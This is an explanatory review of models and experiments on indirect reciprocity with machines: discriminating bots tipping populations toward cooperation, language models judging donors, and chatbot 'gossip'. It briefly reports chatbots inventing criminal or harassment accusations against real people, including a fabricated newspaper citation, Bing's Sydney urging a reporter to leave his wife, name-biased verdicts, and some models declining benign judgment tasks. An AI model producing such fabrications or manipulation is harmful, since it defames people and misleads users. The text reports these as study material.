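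Manoli and colleagues cite earlier studies in which people blamed self-driving cars more than human drivers for accidents, but also others in which people blamed service robots less than the firms using them. Nearly all of this work is about harm, so it is less clear who gets the credit when a machine helps somebody. An owner would need to know this to decide whether a generous machine is worth its cost.

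### Gossip about machines

Most people will learn about most machines from others, so it matters whether people share reports about machines as readily as reports about people, and whether listeners act on those reports. A limited search found no experiment that tests either question, though some may exist. Two papers with promising titles are instead about machines that gossip. *AI Gossip* (2025) discusses chatbots that spread stories about people, and *Do AI Agents Gossip?* (2026) compares how online communities of AI agents and of humans talk about absent third parties.

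The studies by Longoni and colleagues come closest to testing how listeners respond. Participants knew about an algorithm only from a written report, which changed what they expected from other algorithms. The researchers also found that such reports can make people less inclined to use public services. But participants read news stories chosen by the experimenters, not remarks by someone who had dealt with the machine. They also didn't have to decide whether to give up something of their own to help a machine.

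Researchers could adapt Sommerfeld's gossip experiment to fill this gap. Some players would be known bots with the same records as human players. Participants would choose whom to write about, and others would read the comments before deciding whether to give money.

How much people will gossip about machines is hard to predict. If people think machines are all alike, they have a reason to pass on a warning about one, because it is useful to anybody who might meet another. But people also gossip to strengthen friendships and keep each other in line, and a story about a machine may be less useful for those purposes.

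## Evolutionary models with machines as players

The experiments described so far show how people treat machines over a short series of encounters, but not whether people would change their habits after long contact with machines. Researchers explore this with evolutionary models, in which simulated people tend to adopt whichever strategies earn the most. The machines in these models are usually fixed-strategy agents, whose programmed behaviour never changes.

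The model by Pires and Santos addresses a problem that Nowak and Sigmund identified. Discriminators can persist where they are already common, but a few of them cannot take over a population in which nobody helps. The outcome may differ if those few are machines, because a machine keeps discriminating even when it does worse as a result.

### How such a model runs

Each player has a strategy, such as always helping, never helping or discriminating. The model then repeats four steps:

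1. **Play.** Players meet at random, one as donor and one as recipient, and the donor helps or refuses.
2. **Reputation update.** An observer applies the assessment rule, and everyone learns the donor's new reputation.
3. **Imitation.** Now and then a player compares earnings with another player and may copy that player's strategy.
4. **Random change.** Occasionally a player switches to a strategy at random, so no strategy disappears for good.

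Reputations change much faster than strategies, so players compare what they earn once reputations have settled. If the other player earns Δ more, the chance of copying them is usually

1/(1 + e^(−βΔ)).

The strength of selection, β, is how strongly earnings influence whom people copy. The chance of copying a player who earns one unit less is 48% when β = 0.1, which makes imitation almost random, and 8% when β = 2.5.

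### When discriminating pays

A simplified case illustrates when a discriminator earns more than a player who never helps. In it, nobody makes mistakes, everyone shares the same opinion of each player, and observers use simple standing or stern judging. A share y of the players discriminate and the rest never help.

Discriminators are always in good standing, because they refuse only bad recipients and both rules approve of that. Players who never help lose their good name when they refuse a good recipient and regain it when they refuse a bad one. If g is the share of the whole population in good standing, a player who never helps is good with probability 1 − g. Therefore

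g = y + (1 − y)(1 − g), which gives g = 1/(2 − y).

If half the players discriminate, two-thirds of the population is in good standing, including a third of those who never help.

When the recipient is bad, both kinds of player refuse and both end up with a good name, so neither gains on the other. When the recipient is good, the discriminator pays c and keeps her good name. The other player saves c but gets a bad name, which costs him the next donation if the next donor is a discriminator. That loss is worth y × b on average. Since a share g of recipients are good, the discriminator's advantage per round is

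g × (yb − c).

Discriminating therefore earns more than never helping only if y > c/b. With b = 2 and c = 1, more than half the population must discriminate. At y = 0.4, a discriminator earns about 0.13 less per round than someone who never helps, and at y = 0.6, about 0.14 more. If people adopted whichever strategy earned more, discriminators would die out from any starting share below one-half and spread from any share above it.

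### How a few machines can tip a population

Pires and Santos simulated a population of 100 with b = 2 and c = 1. They included three kinds of error, each with a 1% chance: a donor does the opposite of what she intended, an observer records the wrong reputation, or a donor mistakes the recipient's reputation. Without machines, most players ended up never helping. The researchers then replaced some of the people with discriminating machines and measured the share of all decisions, including the machines', that were to help.

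Under simple standing and stern judging, four or five machines were enough to tip the population into widespread cooperation. When the benefit of help was only 1.1 times its cost, about 15 machines were needed. The paper gives these thresholds as 0.05% and 0.15%, but they are fractions of the population, because 0.05% of 100 players would be less than one machine. In the illustration above, the break-even shares of discriminators are 50% and 91%, so far fewer machines than discriminators are needed.

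Payoffs alone can't explain this, because discriminating still loses money when only 5% of players do it. But the machines never change strategy, so people can always copy them. Suppose four machines and four people discriminate. A player who never helps can copy any of the eight, but only the four people can switch to never helping. The number of discriminators will therefore stay the same on average even if each possible switch towards discriminating is only half as likely as each possible switch away from it.

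This advantage shrinks as discriminators spread. With 20 discriminators, all 20 can be copied and 16 can switch to another strategy. But the loss from discriminating also shrinks, from 0.44 per round with 8 discriminators to 0.33 with 20. In a population of 100, chance can then raise the number of discriminators past half. If it doesn't, discriminating can spread again later, because the machines never stop discriminating. Once more than half the players discriminate, discriminating earns more than not discriminating, so people have a reason to continue.

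Pires and Santos also ran the model with people unable to copy machines, to see how much the results depended on such copying. The machines had a weaker effect, but the pattern was the same. So machines also help by changing what people earn, since they reward people in good standing and refuse the rest. This check matters because people may not copy the habits of something they know to be a machine.

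Reputation is essential to the result. Under a rule that always rates everyone as good, discriminating machines helped everybody, and cooperation rose only in proportion to the number of machines. Under image scoring, cooperation rose to a peak and then declined slightly as the number of machines grew. Under shunning, the machines made little difference.

The results for simple standing and stern judging are also fairly robust to mistakes. Cooperation dropped only when observers and donors misjudged reputations often, but then it dropped sharply. Under image scoring and shunning, error rates of 1% already had a noticeable effect.

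### Machines with other strategies or fixed reputations

Pires and Santos also tried machines that always help and machines that never help. In other versions, the machines discriminated but had a fixed reputation, so that people regarded them as good or bad whatever they did. These versions represent blanket optimism or scepticism about technology. The results for b = 2 and c = 1 were as follows:

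| Kind of machine | Simple standing and stern judging | Image scoring | Shunning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discriminates, earns its reputation | Widespread cooperation from about 4–5% machines | Moderate rise, then a slight decline | Little effect |
| Discriminates, always seen as good | Widespread cooperation | Larger rise | Widespread cooperation |
| Discriminates, always seen as bad | Rise, then decline | Rise, then decline | No similar rise |
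| Always helps | Little change among people | Little change among people | Little change among people |
| Never helps | No lasting cooperation | No lasting cooperation | No lasting cooperation |

Machines that always help do little to raise people's cooperation because they reward everyone equally. In the illustration, they would give as much to somebody who never helps as to a discriminator, so discriminating would still be worthwhile only if y > c/b, and these machines would not count towards y. In the original results, people's own cooperation stayed about the same, but *The Impact of Artificial Agents in Human Cooperation Through Indirect Reciprocity* (Pires, 2025), a summary of doctoral research, makes the stronger claim that such machines encourage people to defect.

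Machines that never help did much more damage. Even a few prevented lasting cooperation under every rule, including when the benefit of help was high. These machines also never change their strategy, so there is always a player that refuses everyone for others to copy.

The always-good machines made the biggest difference under shunning, where people can earn a good reputation only by helping someone who already has one. When nearly everyone has a bad reputation, people rarely get that chance. The machines provide it, and people who earn a good reputation by helping them can then give others the same chance.

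A few machines can promote cooperation even if everyone always considers them bad, because they help good people and refuse bad ones, as other discriminators do. In larger numbers they reduce cooperation, partly because discriminators refuse to help them. If half the population consists of these machines, discriminators will refuse half of all recipients, however well people treat each other. A fall in cooperation therefore doesn't show that people became less helpful to other people.

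The effect of machines also depends on the benefit of help. When the benefit was five times the cost, people already cooperated fairly often without machines under simple standing and stern judging. Adding always-bad machines then reduced cooperation under stern judging, while under simple standing cooperation rose and then fell. Distrust of machines may therefore do more harm where people already cooperate often than where they rarely do.

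### When helping everyone works better

*Discriminatory or Samaritan* (Booker, Miranda and colleagues, 2023) appears to contradict these results. In its model, 100 simulated people play single rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, and each either cooperates with everyone or defects against everyone. "Samaritan" machines always cooperate. "Discriminatory" machines know in advance what their partner will do and copy it.

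Samaritan machines produced much more cooperation than discriminating ones when selution was weak (β = 0.1), even when there were fewer of them, but discriminating machines did better when selection was strong (β = 2.5). The pattern was similar when players interacted only with their neighbours on a grid or in a network with a few highly connected members. *Emergence of cooperation in the one-shot Prisoner's dilemma* (Zimmaro, Miranda and colleagues, 2024), the published version of this work, reports the same dependence on selection.

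Samaritans, machines that help everybody, don't make cooperation profitable, because a defector still saves the cost of helping, whoever the partner is. They increase cooperation only because people copy them. When selection is weak, people often copy Samaritans even though defectors earn more. For 20 Samaritans among 100 people, with b = 2 and c = 1, the formula of Booker and colleagues gives nearly universal cooperation when selection is weak (β = 0.1) and almost none when it is stronger (β = 1).

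In this model, discriminating machines make cooperation more profitable, but defectors cannot learn to cooperate by copying them, because the machines defect against defectors. The machines therefore affect behavior only through payoffs, which matter little when selection is weak.

The simulated people also have no option to discriminate, unlike those in the model by Pires and Santos. This explains most of the disagreement about discriminating machines. If people can learn to discriminate, each one who does adds to the share of players who reward good conduct, so a few machines can start an increase that people complete. If people can't, machines must make up the whole share. The formula of Booker and colleagues implies that among 100 people, with b = 2 and c = 1, it takes 102 discriminating machines to make cooperation advantageous. That is just over half the total population, so the break-even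 share is again c/b.

The results for machines that help everyone are harder to reconcile. In both models people can copy such machines, but only Booker and colleagues found that copying them spreads cooperation. The strength of selection may explain the difference. The models also define success differently, because nobody in a single prisoner's dilemma can earn a reputation that brings help from others.

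How closely people follow earnings therefore matters a great deal, and whether they copy machines matters even more. Zimmaro and colleagues found that when people can tell machines from humans, cooperation is higher if they ignore how well the machines do. This fits the explanation above, since Samaritans earn little and look less attractive to anyone who checks their earnings.

The experiments offer limited support for Samaritans. Wang and colleagues found that students exploited language-model agents that nearly always cooperated, and cooperated less with them than with people. However, Harrell and Traeger found that people who played with a partner who always cooperated became slightly more cooperative with somebody new, although a tit-for-tat partner had a larger effect. People may therefore adopt some of a machine's behavior even if they exploit it.

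When selection is strong, a related model gives more support for machines that discriminate. Song, Cimpeanu and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution of fairness in hybrid populations with specialised AI agents*, simulated the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum and both get nothing if the other refuses. Each role had 100 people. Proposers offered either half or a tenth, and receivers either accepted any offer or insisted on half.

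With very strong selection (β = 100), machines that always offered half had no effect on people. Making fair division the norm took about 58 machines that refused low offers, but only about 8 that offered half to receivers who insisted on it and a tenth to everyone else. Machines of this last kind give people a financial reason to insist on fairness, but only by short-changing those who don't.

When the researchers varied the size of the offers and the strength of selection, fair division took over almost completely in about half of the cases with discriminating machines, compared with 88% of those with unconditional machines. The comparison is uneven because the tests of unconditional machines included up to 100 in each role, while discriminating machines could only be proposers.

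### Machines that copy people

*Promoting Cooperation in the Public Goods Game using Artificial Intelligent Agents* (Hintze and Adami, 2024) considers machines that copy a person's behaviour instead of setting an example. Its 1,024 simulated people play a public goods game in groups of five. Each member can contribute one unit to a common pot, which is multiplied by r. A contributor gets back r/5 of her own unit, so she recovers the full unit only if r is at least 5.

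The study replaced some of each player's fellow group members with machines and compared three machine policies over 10,000 generations. Under the first, the machines always contributed, which made everyone richer but left the threshold for r at 5, because each unit a player contributed still returned only r/5 to that player.

In the second, each player controlled how often the machines in her group contributed. Players made the machines contribute, since the machines bore the cost, but still kept their own money unless r was at least 5. Hintze and Adami compare this to a driver who programs self-driving cars to give way to her, so that she benefits without having to give way herself.

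The third policy, in which the machines copied the player, did change people's behaviour. Let k be the number of other members and ρ the share of them that are machines. By contributing one unit, a player now adds 1 + ρk units to the pot, and she gets back a share r/(k + 1) of each. Contributing pays if

r ≥ (k + 1)/(ρk + 1).

When a player is in a group with four others, the threshold falls from 5 without machines to 2.5 if one of the four is a machine and to about 1.7 if two are. If all four are machines, the player gains by contributing whenever the pot grows at all. A selfish player has reason to contribute because the machines copy the player's choice and contribute nothing if the player contributes nothing.

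A machine that copies a player's choice is a kind of discriminator, because it rewards contributors and withholds from others. But it responds to her current choice, whereas a discriminator in indirect reciprocity responds to how she treated somebody else earlier. Hintze and Adami assume that the machines observe her choice perfectly, and acknowledge that real machines would make mistakes. If a machine detected the choice only three-quarters of the time and otherwise acted independently of it, it would count as three-quarters of a machine in the formula. With two such machines among the four other members, the threshold would be 2 instead of 1.7.

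Adding machines always makes cooperation easier in this model, but Fu, Chen and Christakis (2026), in *On the optimal integration of intelligent agents into network systems*, found that a network can have too many. In their simulations, people interact only with their neighbours and can copy only other people. Some machines reward cooperators but not defectors, while neutral machines give nothing to anyone.

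For bots that reward cooperators, the smallest share that makes cooperation more common than defection is

((c/b)k − 1)/(k − 1),

where k is the number of neighbours each player has. With four neighbours, b = 2 and c = 1, this is one-third. As the number of neighbours grows, the threshold approaches c/b, the same break-even share as before. It is lower in a sparse network because cooperators tend to have other cooperators as neighbours and benefit from their help.

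Even neutral bots promoted cooperation, though at the same parameter values they had to make up two-thirds of the network. They did this by separating some cooperators from defectors who would exploit them and by reducing the number of people each person dealt with.

In simulations of 800 players under conditions that favoured cooperation more, where the recipient of help gained 3.5 times what the helper gave up, cooperation was highest when bots made up 40% to 50% of the network. Above that share, bots broke up groups of cooperators and left people with fewer neighbours to learn from. Cooperation fell back towards 50%, the level random choice would produce, but defection did not take over. The formulas assume that selection is very weak, so the researchers recommend studying stronger selection before relying on them.

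The models disagree widely about how many discriminating machines it takes when help is worth twice its cost:

| Model | Can people learn to discriminate? | Can people learn discrimination from machines? | Share of machines needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pires and Santos | Yes | Yes | About 4–5% |
| Fu and colleagues, four neighbours each | No | No | 33% |
| Booker and colleagues, everyone meets everyone | No | No | Just over 50% |

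The first figure is the point at which cooperation becomes widespread, while the other two are the points at which it becomes more common than defection. Even so, the difference is large enough to show that a few machines can transform a population only if people also learn to discriminate.

### If people hold back from helping machines

In the model by Pires and Santos, people treat a machine in good standing as they would treat a person, but Harrell and Traeger's participants gave less to bots than to people with the same record. The illustration suggests that this difference may not be a serious problem for the model, although it seems like one.

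In the extreme case, human discriminators never help machines, but machines still help people in good standing. Discriminators and people who never help then treat machines the same way, so observers judge them the same way in those encounters. The two strategies differ only when the recipient is a person. Helping that person still costs c and protects future help worth y × b, because machines are among the players that reward it. Discriminators therefore still do better than people who never help if y > c/b.

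People could still suffer if observers disapprove of those who refuse to help machines, because more people would have a bad reputation at any given time. This disapproval would affect about one encounter in twenty if five of the 100 players were machines, and about one in seven if 15 were.

The machines would also earn less, so people would have less reason to copy them. But this makes little difference at the start, when people rarely help each other and so there is little help to withhold. By the time people help each other regularly, they can copy human discriminators instead.

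People's judgments of machines could cause more trouble, because observers may not accept justified defection from a machine. In the illustration, about half the players are in bad standing when almost nobody helps, so a discriminating machine, which refuses to help them, would look bad to such observers about half the time. The results for always-bad machines suggest that a few discriminating machines could still promote cooperation under these conditions, but that adding more could reduce it.

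The starting point may also be unrealistic. Pires and Santos added machines to a simulated population that hardly cooperated, whereas many of Harrell and Traeger's participants already rewarded good conduct. In that experiment, the return on helping a person almost exactly equalled the cost. Machines might move such a group toward cooperation more easily than the simulated one, or they might add little to what people already do.

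People also may not change strategies as the models assume. They often can't see what others earn, and Hintze and Adami note that emotions, social norms and biases affect their choices too. Pires acknowledges a gap between theory and experiments on indirect reciprocity and is developing studies of the reputations people give to humans and machines.

The experiments described so far do not test the main prediction, that adding a few discriminating machines makes people help each other more. Harrell and Traeger's rings always contained two bots, so the experiment had no comparison with rings of people only. Mutzner and colleagues varied how a bot behaved in groups of four, but participants could not see what each member had contributed.

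Their experiment also could not show whether machines that copy people make contributing profitable. In a group of four, a bot that copied one player would make contributing profitable only if the experimenters at least doubled the pot, but they multiplied it by 1.5. Participants contributed anyway, as people sometimes do even when cooperation is unprofitable.

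## Machines that judge and report on others

In the model where four or five machines were enough to spread cooperation, everyone held the same opinion of each player. People who form their own opinions cooperate much less, because they disagree about who deserves help. A machine that keeps one record of everybody could reduce this disagreement, either by how it treats people or by reporting its judgments. But if many people rely on the same machine, they will also share its mistakes.

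### The punishment dilemma

Suppose Anna, Ben and Carla all want to help decent people and refuse cheats. They judge each other by simple standing, a rule under which the only wrong is refusing to help a decent person. Last week Dan refused to help a decent neighbour. Anna and Ben saw this and think badly of him, but Carla missed it and still thinks well of him.

1. Dan asks Ben for help, and Ben refuses.
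2. Anna considers the refusal justified. Carla considers it unjustified, so she now thinks badly of Ben.
3. Ben asks Carla for help, and she refuses. Anna still thinks well of Ben, so she now thinks badly of Carla.
4. Carla asks Anna for help, and Anna refuses. Anyone who missed Carla's refusal of Ben will now think badly of Anna.

Refusals are spreading among three well-meaning people because one of them missed one event, even though nobody misread what they did see. Theorists call this the punishment dilemma. Like discriminators under image scoring, Ben cannot refuse a cheat and still keep a good reputation with everyone.

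How much harm this does depends on whether people think badly of the same individuals. *We both think you did wrong* treats this agreement as separate from how favourable opinions are on average. If a share r of all opinions are good and people form them independently, two observers agree about a third person with probability r² + (1 − r)². When 60% of opinions are good, that is 52%. But if everyone thinks well of the same 60% of people and badly of the rest, observers always agree, although the average opinion is the same.

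Under stern judging, which also condemns helping a bad person, disagreement can remove the reward for helping. Suppose each opinion is equally likely to be good or bad, whatever other people think. A player who always helps has the approval of the half of observers who like the recipient, and a player who never helps has the approval of the other half. A discriminator has the approval of observers who share her opinion of the recipient, who are also half. All three players therefore receive the same amount of help, so the one who never helps earns the most.

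### One machine that meets everybody

Pires and Santos built a second model, published in 2025, to test whether a machine can ease this dilemma. It works much like the first, except that each of the 100 simulated people keeps a private view of everyone else. In each interaction, a person meets the machine with probability τ and otherwise meets another person. The machine could be a single system or many copies that share one database, so it has only one view of each person.

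People judge each other by one of the four common assessment rules, but they judge the machine by image scoring, which considers only whether it helped. This reflects the evidence that people give a machine's intentions less weight. The machine never announces its opinions, and in the main version of the model people cannot copy it, so it can affect them only through what they earn and how they judge each other.

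Without the machine, people hardly cooperated under any rule except image scoring, even when the recipient gained much more than the helper gave up. Image scoring did better because it doesn't need observers to agree about the recipient, but cooperation stayed below 65%.

A discriminating machine rewards people it rates as good, and it can identify defectors more easily than people can, partly because it observes how each person treats it. Since everyone judges the machine only by its acts, people also mostly agree about whether it is good, and therefore about anyone who helps or refuses it.

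A simplified case shows why some rules require more contact with the machine than others. Suppose nobody makes mistakes and nobody helps, and Anna is deciding whether to start helping everyone. Only the machine might reward her. If it rates her as good more often than it does the others, by a margin D, helping pays when

τ × D × b > c.

Under image scoring, the machine always rates Anna as good and the others as bad, so D is 1. Under shunning, Anna can earn a good rating only by helping someone good. The machine counts itself as good but rates everyone else as bad, so D is only τ. Under simple standing, the others are also rated good some of the time, because refusing to help a bad person counts as justified, and D is 1/(2 − τ). Under stern judging, both of these effects lower D.

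| Rule people use for each other | What a discriminating machine did in the simulations | When helping pays in the simplified case | Contact needed if b is five times c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image scoring | Raised cooperation from a modest level, with little contact | τ > c/b | 20% |
| Simple standing | Raised cooperation to a very high level, with little contact | τ/(2 − τ) > c/b | 33% |
| Shunning | Had little effect at first, then suddenly made cooperation almost universal | τ² > c/b | 45% |
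| Stern judging | Had little effect at first, then suddenly made cooperation almost universal | τ²/(2 − τ) > c/b | 54% |

The percentages come from the simplified case and need not match the simulations, which include errors, chance and human discriminators. But the norms rank in the same order. Pires and Santos found that image scoring and simple standing needed little contact with the machine, while shunning and stern judging needed more.

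Once cooperation took hold under simple standing, most people helped unconditionally and only a minority discriminated. Pires and Santos describe this as people delegating discrimination to the machine. This delegation could leave people vulnerable to defectors if the machine stopped working.

More cooperation sometimes came with more disagreement. Disagreement fell under simple standing and stern judging but rose under shunning. Under shunning, people had previously agreed that almost everyone was bad, and they disagreed more once some people began to earn good reputations.

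Judging the machine only by its acts had mixed effects. When people instead judged it by the rule they used for each other, cooperation was higher under simple standing and easier to reach under stern judging, but harder to reach under shunning. Disagreement also stayed at its maximum under stern judging, because people no longer agreed about the machine either. In general, the machine did more good when people judged it leniently.

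Machines with other strategies did not increase cooperation. A machine that always helps reduced cooperation under image scoring and simple standing, and in most cases left it at zero under the other two rules. People's reputations matter less the more often they meet such a machine. A machine that never helps discouraged cooperation in most cases.

### How language models judge helping and refusing

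A chatbot can also influence reputations directly, by telling a user what to think of somebody. *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation* (Pires, Samson and colleagues, 2025) examined which assessment rules such advice would follow. The researchers gave 21 language models short descriptions of one person helping or refusing to help another. Each description included the model's supposed earlier opinion of the recipient, and the model had to judge the donor "good" or "bad".

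The researchers generated the cases from five templates and nine contexts, which ranged from no context to a request for money to buy food. They used 16 names, associated with men and women from four parts of the world, which gives 240 ordered pairs of donor and recipient. Combining these with two possible acts and two possible reputations for the recipient gives 5 × 9 × 240 × 2 × 2 = 43,200 cases.

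These seven models show the range of results. The figures are the share of "good" verdicts on the donor:

| Language model | Helped a good person | Refused a good person | Helped a bad person | Refused a bad person | Closest rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5 Mini | 100% | 0% | 100% | 3% | Image scoring |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 100% | 0% | 96% | 14% | Image scoring |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 20% | 100% | 69% | Simple standing |
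| Llama 3.3 70B | 100% | 2% | 27% | 83% | Stern judging |
| Gemma 2 27B | 96% | 0% | 46% | 1% | Between shunning and image scoring |
| Grok 2 | 100% | 0% | 72% | 51% | No clear rule |
| Llama 2 7B | 100% | 85% | 100% | 84% | None, since it approves of nearly everything |

Nearly all the models approved of helping a good person and disapproved of refusing one, but they disagreed about helping or refusing a bad one. Most models' judgments fell between image scoring and simple standing, and within most families the newer and larger models were closer to simple standing.

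Individual models could disagree widely. Claude 3.5 Haiku approved of refusing a bad person in 14% of cases and Llama 3.3 70B in 83%, so they gave opposite verdicts in at least two-thirds of those cases. Two people who saw the same refusal but consulted different chatbots could easily end up in Ben and Carla's position.

Details that should not matter also affected the verdicts. Changing the gender or apparent origin of the names shifted the average share of good verdicts by up to almost ten percentage points. For example, the models were more lenient when a woman refused to help a man than when a man refused to help a woman. Context had a larger effect. Models were almost 40% less likely to approve of refusing to help a bad person when the description specified the help and its costs and benefits than when it was vague.

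Some models often declined to answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Phi-4 did so especially when the donor had refused to help. The researchers left unanswered cases out of the averages, so the figures for these two models cover only the cases they judged.

### What changes when the instructions change

Pires and colleagues also tested four models with one of four instructions added to the cases. One instruction stated that the verdict could influence whether other people help in future, and that the goal was to maximise cooperation. This moved the models towards image scoring. For example, Gemini 1.5 Pro's approval rate rose from 62% to 87% for people who helped a bad person, and fell from 70% to 44% for those who refused to help one.

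When asked whether their verdict clearly rewarded cooperation and discouraged defection, all four models became harsher on people who refused to help recipients with bad reputations. Both instructions therefore made the models less accepting of such justified defection, although most theories of indirect reciprocity rely on it.

The other two instructions had less predictable effects. When the researchers asked models to imagine being in the donor's place, Phi-4 judged people who refused to help bad people less harshly, while Llama 3.1 8B judged people more harshly overall. When they asked models what would happen if everyone judged the same way, Llama 3.1 8B rated almost everyone as bad, and its approval of people who helped a good person fell from 85% to 2%. Qwen 2.5 7B barely changed under any of the instructions.

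Newer models have since replaced all of these. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect reciprocity beyond pairwise interactions*, tested GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on a public goods game with three players. An observer judges whether a player was right to contribute, given the reputations of that player and the other two. The researchers called the two acts X and Y so that words like "cooperate" would not influence the answer, and ran each case 50 times.

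They first worked out which assessment rules can sustain cooperation in such groups. The most robust rules share the principle that a player should contribute if both of the others are good, but a player in good standing should hold back if exactly one of them is bad. A rule has to specify a verdict in 12 situations. The principle settles five and leaves seven open, so 2⁷ = 128 rules follow it. When each contribution grew by only 10% before the group shared it, only these rules kept cooperation stable.

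In the model, players who stop contributing at the first sign of free riding keep free riders from spreading. Holding back from a whole group because of one bad member may seem unfair, but a player cannot contribute to a common pot without also benefiting that member.

With no further guidance, both language models' judgments largely matched image scoring. The models approved of holding back more often when the researchers described the most successful two-player rules, or explained that the aim was to sustain cooperation and resist free riding. This increase occurred mostly when both of the other players had bad reputations. When only one did, the models approved in only a minority of runs.

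Wei and colleagues call the models "overly forgiving". This criticism assumes everyone shares the same view of each player. If people hold private views, a judge that often approves of refusals can also spread disagreement.

### What happens if people follow the machine's advice

Pires and colleagues put the language models' verdicts into an evolutionary model of 100 people, all of whom adopt whatever opinion the language model gives. Help was worth five times its cost. When reputations were public, the four standard rules produced these levels of cooperation:

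| Rule | Share of decisions that were to help |
|---|---|
| Stern judging | 96% |
| Simple standing | 75% |
| Image scoring | 51% |
| Shunning | 24% |

Most of the language models judge people by rules between image scoring and simple standing, so their advice would produce cooperation in roughly 50% to 75% of cases. Llama 3.3 70B, the only one close to stern judging, produced the most cooperation. GPT-4o produced less than its resemblance to simple standing suggests, because it sometimes approved of people who refused to help a good recipient. Llama 2 7B approved of nearly everyone and produced no cooperation.

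The ranking changed when reputations were private. Llama 3.3 70B went from the best result to almost no cooperation, while Claude 3.5 Haiku, which is close to image scoring, produced a moderate amount. The instruction to maximise cooperation therefore moved models towards a rule that works only moderately well with public reputations but is the most reliable with private ones.

These results also show that people can consult the same machine and still disagree. In the private version, everyone follows the same language model, but each person describes the recipient to it differently. If Carla describes Dan as good and Anna describes him as bad, the model can give them opposite verdicts on Ben. To agree, they would also need a common record of what Dan did.

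Pires and colleagues assume in their model that people always accept the advice. They cite evidence that language models can influence human judgements, but acknowledge that researchers have hardly studied whether this extends to judging who deserves help. They also consider only one language model at a time. If people used several, differences between the language models would cause further disagreement.

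### When everyone relies on the same mistake

Suppose Anna helps somebody, and each observer has a 1% chance of misreading what she did. If 100 people judge her separately, about one of them will wrongly think badly of her, and the other 99 will still help her. If all 100 rely on one machine with the same error rate, usually none of them will misjudge her, but there is a 1% chance that all of them will.

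The average loss is the same, but a shared error has the advantage of not making people disagree. Under simple standing, Anna recovers her good name with everyone the next time she helps. This may be why the machine in Pires and Santos's model still promoted cooperation despite occasional errors, which all its copies shared.

Consistent bias is more dangerous. If a language model judges people with certain names more harshly, they will face the same bias each time somebody consults it, however well they behave. Human observers are also prejudiced, but their prejudices differ, so a person misjudged by some can still get help from others.

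A shared source also makes mistakes harder to correct. *Deception Undermines the Stability of Cooperation in Games of Indirect Reciprocity* distinguishes three sources of false information about reputations: incomplete observation, honest error and deliberate deception. It cites earlier work in which enough rounds of gossip made reputations robust to honest errors. Sommerfeld and colleagues argued that a false comment does little harm as long as it is in the minority. But if ten people repeat what the same chatbot told them, their comments look independent even though they share one source. Anyone who deceives the chatbot can also mislead all its users at once.

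Whether a judge errs towards leniency or harshness also matters. Wei and colleagues found that under 12 of their 128 rules, a population could get stuck with almost everyone in bad standing. This happened when people in bad standing had little chance to recover and the judge wrongly marked people as bad much more often than as good (5% versus 0.01% in their example). With more balanced errors, the population no longer got stuck, because an occasional undeserved good mark lets people start rebuilding their reputations. A forgiving language model may be poor at deterring free riders, but it is less likely to leave almost everyone in bad standing.

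### Chatbots that gossip

Chatbots also make claims about people whose actions they have not observed. In *AI Gossip*, the philosophers Joel Krueger and Lucy Osler argue that some of these claims are best understood as gossip. By their definition, a gossiper tells a hearer something about an absent third person. The information must go beyond common knowledge, and it typically concerns a norm that someone has broken.

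Krueger and Osler argue that gossip from a chatbot can affect the hearer in a similar way to gossip from a person, even if the chatbot has no motive to gossip and no relationship to strengthen by doing so. They accept that chatbots are not conscious. But companies design them to sound friendly, remember earlier conversations and adapt to each user, which may lead people to trust a chatbot's remarks about somebody as they would a friend's.

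The main example is Kevin Roose, a technology reporter for the *New York Times*. In 2023 he wrote about a strange conversation with the chatbot in Microsoft's search engine Bing. The chatbot called itself Sydney, said it loved him and urged him to leave his wife. The article spread widely, and Microsoft restricted the chatbot. Readers later sent Roose hostile comments that other companies' chatbots had made about him. Google's Gemini accused him of sensationalism, and Meta's Llama 3 produced several paragraphs about his faults that ended with "I hate Kevin Roose".

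AI researchers think discussions of the Sydney affair probably entered the training data of these later systems. Krueger and Osler describe this as gossip between chatbots, and call it "feral" because nothing keeps it plausible. A person who exaggerates too much loses the listener's trust, but this check is missing when one system's text about somebody is used to train another.

The evidence for gossip between chatbots is weak. Krueger and Osler believe that the accusations did not come from human critics, but this is hard to confirm without access to the training data. The case does show that one widely discussed event can damage somebody's standing with several companies' chatbots at once. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026) and other studies examine the separate question of whether agents built on language models gossip with each other directly.

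Three other cases from 2023 are simpler, because ChatGPT's claims were false:

- An Australian mayor threatened to sue OpenAI after ChatGPT described him as having gone to prison for bribery.
- An American radio host sued OpenAI because ChatGPT had reported that he stood accused of embezzling money from a charity.
- ChatGPT reported that the legal scholar Jonathan Turley had faced an accusation of sexual harassment on a student trip to Alaska. It cited a *Washington Post* article that does not exist, and he had never taken students to Alaska.

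False reports like these weaken indirect reciprocity because they have nothing to do with how a person behaved. Suppose a share f of the reports that reach potential donors are inventions, which are just as likely to be about a generous person as a selfish one. Only the remaining reports reward good conduct, so Nowak and Sigmund's condition becomes

q × (1 − f) > c/b.

If help benefits the recipient twice as much as it costs the helper, and people hear about each other three-quarters of the time, helping stops being worthwhile once a third of reports are invented. Nobody has measured what share of chatbots' reports about people are invented, and it probably varies with how much accurate information about a person is available.

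Krueger and Osler are also concerned that people may never learn what chatbots say about them. An employer could ask a chatbot about an applicant, get a damaging answer and hire somebody else without saying why. The applicant could not then correct the claim or make up for it with good conduct. But the documented cases show only what the chatbots produced, not how many people believed it or treated the person described worse as a result. Sommerfeld's experiment with gossip suggests that some people would.

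### Media reports on AI developers

The makers of AI systems have reputations too, and most people learn about them from the media. When Google's search engine suggested adding glue to pizza sauce in 2024, the story spread through social media and then the press, and Google improved the feature. *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?* (Correia da Fonseca, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) models whether such coverage could make developers invest in safety without government regulation.

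Developers in the model choose whether to pay extra to make a product safe, and earn money whenever a user adopts it. Users lose more from an unsafe product than they gain from a safe one. They can adopt every product, adopt none, or follow one of two kinds of media. Good media charge for their reports and are right with probability q, while bad media are free and no more accurate than a coin toss.

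Let x be the share of users who follow good media, B what a developer earns from each adoption and C the extra cost of safety. A safe product gets a favourable report with probability q and an unsafe one with probability 1 − q, so safety pays if

x × (2q − 1) × B > C.

This condition resembles the one for discriminators, with informed users in their place. In one of the paper's examples, q is 0.9, B is 0.4 and C is 0.2, so more than 62.5% of users must follow good media.

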